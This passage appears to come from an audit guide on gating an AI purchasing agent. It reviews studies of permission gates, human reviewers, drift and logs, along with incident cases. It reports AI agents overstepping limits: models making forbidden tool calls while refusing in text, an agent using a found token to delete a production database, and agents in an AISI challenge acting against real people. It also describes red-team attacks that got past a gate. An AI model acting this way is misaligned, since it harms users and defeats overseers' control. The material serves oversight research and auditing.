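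### Refusing in words while acting

Many safety tests of language models examine only what a model writes. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) scored the text and the tool calls separately. It tested six models on scenarios from six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and collected 17,420 usable runs. Most of the scenarios asked for something forbidden, often with a trick to get around the model's safety training. In one pharmaceutical case, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, while its tool calls queried patient records and exported a document.

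This combination of a refusal and a forbidden call occurred 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls in 79% of the runs in which it refused in text. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a high refusal rate in chat still gives an auditor almost no evidence about what a vendor's agent will do with a purchasing tool.

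The rate of forbidden calls can mislead too, because an agent that rarely acts will look safe by this measure, just as a guard that blocks everything will have no false allows. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked by far the safest of the six models, with no forbidden calls in 80% of its runs, but in 74% of its runs it called no tools at all. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models had similar results, with only 11% to 24% of runs free of forbidden calls.

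Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a gate made of fixed rules. With neutral instructions, it reduced leaks of personal data by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents tried forbidden calls about as often as they did without the gate, although the experiment could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 points. The purchasing company therefore shouldn't assume that blocking bad orders will teach its agent to propose fewer of them.

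### Five miss rates for one product

Unusually, both Claude Code's developer and outsiders have published error rates for its gate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), the first independent evaluation, used 128 tasks whose permitted scope was deliberately ambiguous. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the gate let through 115 of 142 actions it should have blocked and blocked 22 of 111 it should have allowed. The table compares the 115-of-142 result with four others.

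| Dangerous or forbidden actions in the test | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to leak data, generated by Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of human testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that exceeded what Anthropic's staff wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Actions that broke mostly unstated limits (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous requests (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 142 | 81% |

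The kind of case matters more than changes to the product between tests. The gate did well when the danger was visible in the command and badly when it depended on what the user had meant to permit. Anthropic's own analysis is consistent with this. In most of the misses it examined among real actions, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. Changes to the product can't explain the pattern, because Yang and colleagues tested a later version than the one behind the 5.7% and 17%. Part of the 81% comes from edits inside the user's project, which the model never checks. Among the actions it did check, the miss rate was 70%.

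An auditor who receives a single error rate from a vendor should therefore ask to see the cases behind it. An order for the wrong grade of solvent is more like the cases at the bottom of the table than those at the top, because nothing in it looks dangerous unless the checker also has the production recipe.

Results on a fixed set of cases also overstate how well a guard will perform against people who study it and adapt. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to attack the gate, and then strengthened the gate against the successful attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a combined set of attacks that Anthropic had seen and attacks that Apollo had withheld. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed.

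### A reviewer that can replace a decision

Some companies let a second model review and change an agent's proposals. The reviewer can fix bad proposals, but it can also spoil good ones. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured both effects with two fairly small open-weight models. In the first experiment, each model reviewed 96 correct proposals and 96 that violated a rule. The task was to choose one of seven policies without pushing a protected party's losses above a limit.

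Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. The first, broad authority, always put the reviewer's recommendation into effect. The second, the evidence gate, did so only if the reviewer supplied a record showing that the original proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't. Ordinary code checked this record against the data.

| Reviewer | Correct results, broad authority | Correct results, evidence gate | Good proposals protected | Repairs blocked |
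|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 180 of 192 | 186 of 192 | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 185 of 192 | 190 of 192 | 5 | 0 |

These gains are small, and for Qwen the confidence interval reaches zero. They were much larger in a harder version, where several policies respected the limit but only one was best. With broad authority, each reviewer replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones, and the evidence gate prevented all of these changes.

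In a second task, choosing public projects, some proposals broke no rule but weren't the best available. Broad authority turned 51% of these proposals into the best choice with Qwen and 87.5% with Mistral. The evidence gate allowed none of these improvements. The gate is better suited to the purchasing company's approved-supplier rule, where code can look up both suppliers, than to judging which supplier offers the best value. The experiment used tables with seven options and a known right answer, so it doesn't show how large either effect would be in a real office.

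In a further test, the reviewer had an explicit option to keep the proposal. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but Mistral replaced all 48, so the option was no substitute for the gate. A company can't assume that a review procedure that works with one model will work with another.

### How well people catch mistakes

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission requests, and later reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. To find out whether people notice the harmful requests, someone has to know which ones they are.

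Anthropic tested whether human reviewers would stop dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's gate blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more earlier requests.

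The gate and the testers caught mostly the same commands. The gate missed 116, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, so adding such a reviewer behind the gate would have reduced the misses to 110. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have been expected to stop about 16 of the 116.

The purchasing company's buyers may well do better than the testers. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. Buyers know their suppliers, and they see only orders that the gate has held for a stated reason. Anthropic also wanted to make its automated gate the default, so it had an interest in the result. But the commands were obviously dangerous, which should have made them easier to notice than a wrong grade of solvent.

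Experiments on automation bias suggest that the information on a buyer's screen matters. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid that was usually right responded to 59% of the events it failed to point out, whereas students without an aid responded to 97%.

Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even long experience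 gave only partial protection. However, the readings affected no patients, and few hospitals would use a system that was wrong so often.

If the purchasing gate shows a buyer "risk score 0.12: low" beside an order it held for another reason, the buyer may stop looking for signs of forgery. The company could hide the score until the buyer has made a first judgment, and test whether this helps.

People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for target objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This is another disadvantage of a very strict gate, which fills the buyers' queue with good orders and so makes bad ones rare.

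### Can a rule that requires oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support their main assumption, that people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse by giving faulty algorithms legitimacy they haven't earned. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and that person takes much of the blame if something goes wrong.

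A purchasing manager could use human approval in the same way, accepting a weak risk score because "a buyer checks everything doubtful" and then holding the buyer responsible for wrongly approving the 60th order of the day.

The usual reply is that poor results reflect poor design, and that companies can improve oversight and measure it. Some evidence supports this. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. People apparently engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones, but this evidence is only suggestive, since a user may reject a plan for being inconvenient rather than dangerous.

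The reply is compatible with Green's proposal, which would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The two differ on whether to give credit for oversight before that evidence exists. An auditor has good reason to side with Green, and shouldn't accept compliance with the EU AI Act's oversight duty in place of that evidence.

### Planting faults among real approvals

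An auditor could ask the purchasing company to repeat Anthropic's experiment with its own buyers. Airports have long done something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

The company would first prepare bad orders of every important kind: wrong grades, repeated orders and forged messages. It could adapt some from past mistakes, including ones that only the laboratory caught, because invented faults may be easier to spot. The software would add the bad orders to the buyers' queue at random times, with the same layout and explanations as real escalations. If a buyer approved one, the software would cancel it before it reached a supplier.

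Buyers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when or with which orders. The company should tell them the results later and group the figures by working conditions rather than by buyer. Otherwise buyers may protect themselves by refusing anything unusual. To detect this, someone should recheck a sample of the real orders that buyers refused.

Suppose the company uses the strict gate setting from the earlier example, which sends buyers 18,698 orders a year, of which 1,868 are bad. Over six months, it plants 400 bad orders, 100 in each of four conditions. These are the invented results:

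| | No deadline | Needed the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 orders waiting | 92 of 100 caught | 86 of 100 caught |
| 20 or more orders waiting | 74 of 100 caught | 56 of 100 caught |

The simple average is 77%, but the conditions are not equally common. Suppose company records show that 20% of real bad orders arrive in the top left condition, 10% in the top right, 40% in the bottom left and 30% in the bottom right. The detection rate in normal work is then

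0.2 × 92% + 0.1 × 86% + 0.4 × 74% + 0.3 × 56% = 73.4%

Buyers would approve 26.6% of the 1,868 bad orders, or 497 a year. The gate releases another 132 by itself, so 629 bad orders a year would go through.

The lenient setting releases 340 bad orders directly but sends buyers only 2,452 orders a year, about ten per working day. Suppose the queue then always stays below 20, and 40% of bad orders still have a same-day deadline. Buyers would detect 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 86% = 89.6% of the 1,660 bad orders they received and approve the other 173. Adding the 340 released directly gives a total of 513.

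| | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad orders released by the gate | 132 | 340 |
| Bad orders approved by buyers | 497 | 173 |
| Total, of 2,000 | 629 | 513 |

About 116 fewer bad orders would get through each year with the lenient gate, although it looks worse when the gate is tested alone. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 20 to about 210, based on 100 planted orders in each condition. The estimate for the lenient gate also depends on buyers working as well all year as they now do in quiet periods. The company should therefore switch to that setting for a trial period and plant more orders before relying on it.

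Planting faults makes bad orders more common, which itself changes the detection rate being measured. Here the effect should be modest, because the share of bad orders in the queue would rise only from 10% to about 14%. The experiments on rare targets suggest that a classroom exercise in which half of the orders were bad would overstate how well buyers detect them, though it would be much easier to run. Buyers may also be more careful while they know they are being tested. If the company plants a few orders every week for as long as the agent is in use, that extra care becomes part of normal work, and the auditor can see whether detection falls as buyers grow used to the agent.

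## Evidence from operation: logs, monitoring and failures

Operating records can reveal problems that every earlier test missed. Real orders contain mistakes that nobody thought to plant in the test orders, and those mistakes occur in their real proportions. Real orders also pass through the version of the system that the company actually runs.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two such problems from spring 2026. In the first, the company added a line to Claude Code's instructions to keep its answers short, after several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. Users then complained about quality. Engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The second problem was a fault that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test failed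 to detect it, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Users noticed these faults because their own work suffered. They will notice a gate's false blocks for the same reason, since the factory will complain if a good order waits too long in a buyer's queue. But a false allow looks like any other order. The laboratory may catch the wrong solvent on delivery, but a duplicate order can sit in the warehouse for months, and the company may not learn that it paid a forger until the real supplier asks for its money. A manager who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to make the gate more and more lenient.

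To find the false allows, someone has to check orders that caused no trouble. Suppose the company uses the lenient setting from the earlier example, which releases 197,548 orders a year, and a buyer rechecks 6,000 of them chosen at random. If 10 turn out to be bad, then

estimated bad orders released = 197,548 × 10 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 329

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 600. If the company also knows the gate escalated about 1,660 bad orders, the estimated false allow rate is 329 ÷ (329 + 1,660), or 17%, with a range of roughly 9% to 27%. At five minutes an order, the review takes 500 hours a year. That is a lot of work for a fairly imprecise estimate, but complaints can't provide even a rough estimate of the rate.

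The reviewer should examine each order some weeks after delivery, when the laboratory result and the invoice are available. Reviewers also miss bad orders, so the company should include some known bad orders in the sample. If reviewers find only 80% of those, the estimate rises to 329 ÷ 0.8, or about 411. The company can review more of the orders that look risky, such as those from new suppliers, as long as it weights the results to account for this. It still has to sample orders with very low risk scores, because those include the forgeries that the check missed completely.

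### Detecting drift

Random review is too slow to catch a sudden change. A sample of 6,000 orders a year is about 115 a week, and the reviewers would find a bad one in only one week in five on average. The company can get faster warning by tracking the inputs (such as the share of orders from new suppliers and the typical amount), the distribution of risk scores, and the share of orders that the gate escalates.

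The lenient gate escalates about 47 orders a week. If chance alone causes the variation, nearly every weekly count should fall between 27 and 67, so the company could investigate any week outside that range. The table shows how well this check would detect two problems.

| | Escalations per week | Bad orders released per year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 47 | 340 |
| A new language model proposes three times as many bad orders | 111 | 1,020 |
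| The false allow rate doubles to 34% | 41 | 680 |

The alarm would detect the first problem within about a week but would usually miss the second. Over three months, escalations would fall from about 613 to 528, too large a drop to blame on chance. But a manager could easily take the drop for good news, since escalations also fall when the agent makes fewer mistakes. The company needs the random review, or planted bad orders, to tell whether the drop comes from the second problem or from fewer mistakes.

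When the company changes the gate itself, it can compare versions directly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for controlling systems built on language models, suggests a simple drift statistic:

*D* = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

The gate's outcomes are "release" and "escalate". Suppose the company runs 10,000 stored orders through both versions, and each version escalates 123 of them. The escalation rate is the same, but 40 orders have moved from "release" to "escalate" and another 40 have moved the other way. *D* is therefore 0.8%, and someone should inspect those 80 orders. A change may be an improvement, and a *D* of zero doesn't prove accuracy, because both versions may make the same mistakes. *D* also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. This matters more for the agent than for the gate, because the agent could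 switch to ordering the wrong solvent and the type of outcome would still be an order.

Case-by-case comparison is useful because a better average can hide new mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how successive versions of several models graded the relevance of a text to a search query, without changing the prompts between versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had graded correctly. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. A company that replaces the model but keeps the prompt runs the same risk, although grading search results is a different task from judging orders.

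No single warning sign seems to predict reliably which cases will go wrong after a model update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several signs, including the new model's confidence, across six benchmarks and found that different signs worked best on different tasks. The company should therefore replay all of its stored cases, not only those on which the new model has low confidence.

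Somebody also has to decide how much drift is acceptable, which *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) treats as a separate step from detecting drift. It is best to decide this in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule that when the language model changes, the company must suspend the agent, discard the old baseline, and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again. Discarding the baseline is sensible even for a company that keeps the old model running in the meantime, because what is normal for one model may be abnormal for the next.

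### When a clean record counts as evidence

A vendor may argue that its gate has run for years without trouble. Safety engineers call this a "proven in use" argument, and IEC 61508 accepts it under certain conditions. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, derive three conditions from the statistics. The earlier use must be representative of the new use, the company must be able to observe every failure and must record each one, and the company must record all the time in use. They add that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix.

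The Ariane 5 rocket did not meet the first condition. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4 and cut back testing partly because of that record. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, which produced a number too large for the software to convert, and its first flight failed in 1996.

How similar the two uses must be is disputed. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, objects that IEC 61508 requires only "sufficiently similar" use, whereas the statistics require the same distribution of inputs. He imagines a temperature sensor with half a million hours of faultless operation in plants that shut down whenever conditions became extreme. A new customer's plant runs in extreme conditions for hours every day. The software has to record more errors at once than before, its log overflows, and the sensor fails every two weeks. Both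 uses were within the sensor's specification, so an assessor could reasonably have called them similar.

An auditor needs to know how many times the purchasing gate could have failed. The gate handled 400,000 orders in two years without an incident, but it could have failed only on the 4,000 or so that were bad. A vendor might pool the records of 100 customers to get a larger number, but suppliers, rules and language models would all differ between customers.

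The argument works fairly well for the fixed rules. Each night, the company can search its purchasing records for any order that the gate released to an unapproved supplier, so it will notice nearly every failure. If the agent proposed 1,000 orders to unapproved suppliers over two years and none got through, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rule fails less than 0.3% of the time, provided the cases are independent. If the agent proposes the same unapproved supplier every Monday, the cases are not independent, and they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

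The argument rarely works for the learned risk score. The company can't observe every false allow, so the second condition isn't met. A new model or prompt in the risk check makes it a different component, and a new model or prompt in the agent changes the orders the check receives. Either change resets the count. If the company replaces a model every two months, only about 330 bad orders arrive between changes. Even if the check caught them all, the company could only rule out false allow rates above 0.9%.

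A reset should remove the credit for past successes but keep the record of past failures. Otherwise, a vendor could erase those failures by releasing a new version.

### What a log must hold

In Ladkin's example, the log that had to record the failure was itself what failed. Thomas (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, proposes that independent auditors check how a company records failures and changes before anyone accepts its operating history, and every year afterwards.

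The log entry for order 118204, described earlier, holds the proposal, the result of each condition, both decisions and the versions in use. A third party who wants to reconstruct the decision without help from the company's staff also needs:

- the information that the gate read, copied at the time, such as the supplier's email and the price quote, because a later search may return something different
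- the risk model's raw output, since a hosted model may give another answer or no longer exist
- the order as the purchasing system sent it, and what happened next, including the delivery, the laboratory result and any cancellation
- every change to the threshold and every occasion when someone overrode or switched off the gate, with a name and a reason
- the same detail for released orders as for escalated ones
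- consecutive entry numbers, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap

An auditor can test the log by picking 20 entries and trying to work out the reason for each decision from the log alone. The auditor should also compare the log with the purchasing system's records, because any order without a log entry bypassed the gate.

### What a signed log proves

Companies can make it hard to change logs without detection. In one common method, each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the entry before it, and the company regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider. If anyone later alters or deletes an old entry, the hashes no longer match. This method can reveal changes made after the software writes the entries, but it can't show that the entries were true or complete when written.

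Attestation goes further by proving which program ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes running an agent and its guard in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that even its operator can't secretly modify. The hardware computes a hash of the program when it loads. For each response, the hardware signs a statement containing this hash and another hash of the input and output. A user who has the guard's public source code can compute the expected hash and compare. In the paper's tests, this check detected every attempt to change the guard's code, the signed statement or the response. The system ran about a third slower this way, and the rented computer cost 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

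Llama Guard 3, one of the guards used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test data, and the signed statement would be equally valid for the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer could also look for inputs that fool the guard, since its code is public. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

For the purchasing agent, attestation could prove that version 2.4 of the gate received order 118204 and returned "escalate", but not that the €5,000 limit was sensible, the approved list was accurate, or the risk score was right. It also wouldn't reveal an order that never reached the gate. The company could block such orders by having the purchasing system reject any order without a valid signed statement.

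### Therac-25: the record of a protected system

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. One software fault appeared only if the operator typed a particular sequence of keys within eight seconds. Another occasionally made the software skip a safety check, because a counter that should have stayed above zero overflowed and went back to zero.

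The Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained one of the same software errors as the Therac-25. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, it also had hardware interlocks, physical devices that limited the consequences. The Therac-25 relied on software for that protection. The Therac-20's good record had depended on its interlocks, so that record was weak evidence that the software was safe without them.

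Suppose that no wrong solvent has reached the drug company's production line in three years. That record is the combined result of the agent, the gate, the buyers and the laboratory, so it would be a mistake for the company to cite it as a reason to cut laboratory testing.

The Therac-25's own clean record before its first accident was also weak evidence. Schäbe and Braband estimate very roughly that the machines had given 50,000 treatments by then. Even with ideal records, that many treatments without a failure could rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 17,000. By January 1987 there had been six accidents in an estimated 100,000 treatments, which is almost exactly that rate.

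Leveson and Turner report that the manufacturer's 1987 repairs to the Therac-25 included a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. The circuit protected against many software errors, including undiscovered ones. But thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software now often controls the hardware backups that remain. An auditor should therefore check whether an agent's safeguard, if described as independent, depends on the same model or database as the gate.

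### Knight Capital and the duty to gate orders

Knight Capital was an American broker whose software, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the software failed on 1 August 2012. A technician installing new code had missed one of Knight's eight servers, which still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on, so new orders sent to that server activated it.

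The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and hadn't retested the rest of the function, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop the error. The firm's systems sent them 97 emails about it before the market opened, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. The monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened and didn't display the limits. When engineers removed the new code from the seven correct servers, those servers began to malfunction too.

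Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to US markets. It is unusually close to a legal requirement for gating logic, although it covers automated trading in general, not AI specifically. The table compares some of its requirements with the SEC's findings and with possible equivalents for the purchasing agent, which the rule doesn't cover.

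| The rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight | Equivalent for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits in total | No firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically | A limit on total weekly spending |
| Rejecting orders that look erroneous or duplicated, singly or over a short period | No comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | A match between every order and a request from the factory |
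| Reviewing the controls' effectiveness at least once a year | Reviews that listed existing controls but never considered a malfunction in SMARS | A review of how the gate itself could fail |
| Annual certification by the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply | A signed statement that names the gate's version and the evidence for it |

The rule also requires brokers to keep the financial limits under their own direct and exclusive control. A broker would probably struggle to meet that condition if it used an AI vendor's checker that the vendor could change at will.

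Knight's certificate shows how little a signature can prove. The wording was a drafting mistake that the chief executive hadn't noticed, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake. They all believed that the company complied. Knight's reviewers had confirmed that each existing control worked as intended, but they hadn't looked for missing controls.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could send bad orders. To see whether the purchasing company has the same habit, an auditor can look in its records for what else it checked after each mistake.

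Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) described it as the first enforcement action under the rule. The main lesson for agents is to put limits where software can still stop an order. Knight had controls earlier in the process, but the fault arose after them, and its monitoring could only show people what had already happened.

### Purolea: approval without knowledge

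Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. FDA's *Warning Letter Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) cites the company for failing to review these documents. Inspectors also told Purolea that it had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

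If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear the output. A lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reads the FDA's warning letter as an objection to the lack of review, not to drafting with AI. The lawyer adds that nobody at the company knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. Inspectors also found many other problems at the site, including insects and filth.

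An approval step would have helped little if the approver had learned the rules from the same AI agent. Missing requirements are especially hard to spot because a document can omit one even when every sentence in it is accurate. If the purchasing company has a language model draft the gate's rules, the auditor should ask who reviewed them, what that person knows about buying pharmaceutical materials, and what they changed.

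The letter also cites Purolea for not properly testing its incoming ingredients and for relying on suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. A company that counts on its laboratory to catch mistakes by the purchasing agent's gate has to show that the laboratory tests incoming ingredients.

### PocketOS: a gate on only one path

In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

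Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to this account, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion command directly to Railway's API. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a database that a person deleted through its website, but there was no such delay for deletions through the API.

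PocketOS had told the agent not to run destructive operations without approval, but as the newsletter ctoadvisor points out, that rule depended entirely on the model following instructions. Railway had a real safeguard, a 48-hour delay, but it did not apply to the programming interface that the agent used. Railway has since added the delay there.

The auditor of the purchasing agent should search every computer the agent can read for passwords and tokens that could place an order, then try them. It would also help if the purchasing system held each released order for an hour before sending it to the supplier, so that a buyer could still cancel a mistake.

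### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Accounts of the same incident often disagree. The OECD entry, which carries an AI-generated summary, mentions significant data loss, while Railway says it recovered all of the customer's data. The cause of a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business is also disputed. Press reports linked the outage to Amazon's AI programming tool Kiro, while Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. The Decoder responds that Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access only afterwards, which fits poorly with the claim that users were simply at fault. Companies write many of these accounts about their own failures, so an auditor should check whether another source supports the technical details.

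Even an accurate case report can't show how often such failures happen. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of times that agents with similar access had the chance to delete a database, and nobody publishes that number. The numerator is also incomplete, since companies have little reason to publicise incidents that outsiders didn't notice. A rise in reports could mean that agents have become less safe, that more companies use them, or that journalists have become more interested in them.

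The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is unusual in giving the total number of runs as well as the number with incidents. AISI's security team noticed strange data transfers during a routine test of agents' hacking abilities. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the figures. AISI had run the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from a single model.

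That is a rate of about 8%, but only for one hacking challenge and one mixture of models. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The figure therefore can't be applied to an agent that buys solvent.

The purchasing company can calculate more relevant rates from its own records if it logs every proposal, including the uneventful ones. For example, it could count how often the agent tries to use a forbidden tool per 10,000 orders. Published cases are more useful for choosing what to test. A single case also refutes a vendor's claim that a failure is impossible, if the vendor's system has the same weakness.

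## Independent review of the decision logic

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who have a stake in the gate passing review: the engineers who wrote it, the vendor who sells its risk model, and the managers who want the agent running. An auditor therefore needs to know who else has checked the gate and how free they were to find fault with it.

### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer of the purchasing gate can be independent of its builders in several respects:

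- in person, if the reviewer wrote none of the material under review
- in organisation, if the reviewer answers to a different manager or works for a different company
- in money, if nobody who wants the gate approved can choose, pay or dismiss the reviewer
- in method, if the reviewer looks for mistakes in a different way from the builders, for example by writing new test orders instead of rereading old results

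A reviewer can be independent in one way but not in others. If the vendor of the risk model hires a testing firm to rerun the vendor's own test set, the testers work for a different company, but the vendor pays them, and they will miss whatever the test set leaves out.

NASA aims for all four kinds of independence when reviewing its most critical software. Its independent verification and validation programme, which grew partly out of the Challenger disaster, uses engineers who took no part in development and form their own view of the problem with their own tools. They decide what to examine, and the development project does not control their budget. They ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it should not, and how it will respond to adverse conditions.

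US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk called for "effective challenge" as well as separation, meaning that objective, knowledgeable people examine a model critically and can get it changed. These reviewers need influence as well as competence and the right incentives. The 2026 guidance that replaced the 2011 version excludes generative AI, but the idea suits a gate well. A review achieves nothing if an outside expert reports that the threshold is too lenient and the purchasing manager can file the report and carry on.

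### How much independence the standards require

IEC 61508 ties the independence of the safety assessor to the integrity level. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from a maker of industrial control systems, reproduces the standard's table, which amounts to this:

| Level | Least independent assessor that the standard accepts |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Another person |
| SIL 2 | Another person, or another department in difficult cases |
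| SIL 3 | Another department, or another organisation in difficult cases |
| SIL 4 | Another organisation |

A case is difficult if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the design or its technology is unusually new or complex. A learned check that supervises a language model would usually meet this definition, so a company applying the standard to its gate should take the stricter option.

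An internal group can count as "another organisation" if its management and other resources are separate from the developers', according to a note in the standard cited by Omron, which makes automation equipment. A small company may have to hire an outsider even to find an independent person. Intertek (2026), which sells these assessments, advises companies to plan for independence from the start, because adding it late can delay a project.

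DO-178C requires independence for certain objectives. Ansys, a supplier of engineering software, explains that someone who did not produce the item must check it. Rapita Systems counts 33 of 71 objectives that require independence at Level A, 21 of 69 at Level B, 8 of 62 at Level C and 5 of 26 at Level D. A colleague on the same team can often meet this requirement. More independent review has to come from the certification authority, which may delegate much of the work back to the manufacturer.

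### What the 737 MAX's reviewers did not know

The FAA authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of 737 MAX approvals to such employees at Boeing. The review's specialists, who came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world. But they found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the function involved in both crashes, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. They also heard of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised engineers.

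Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds during the project, which made a relatively mild function much more aggressive. The certification documents did not reflect this change. No document Boeing submitted evaluated MCAS as one complete function, and the analysis was so fragmented that reviewers had difficulty judging whether MCAS met the rules. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

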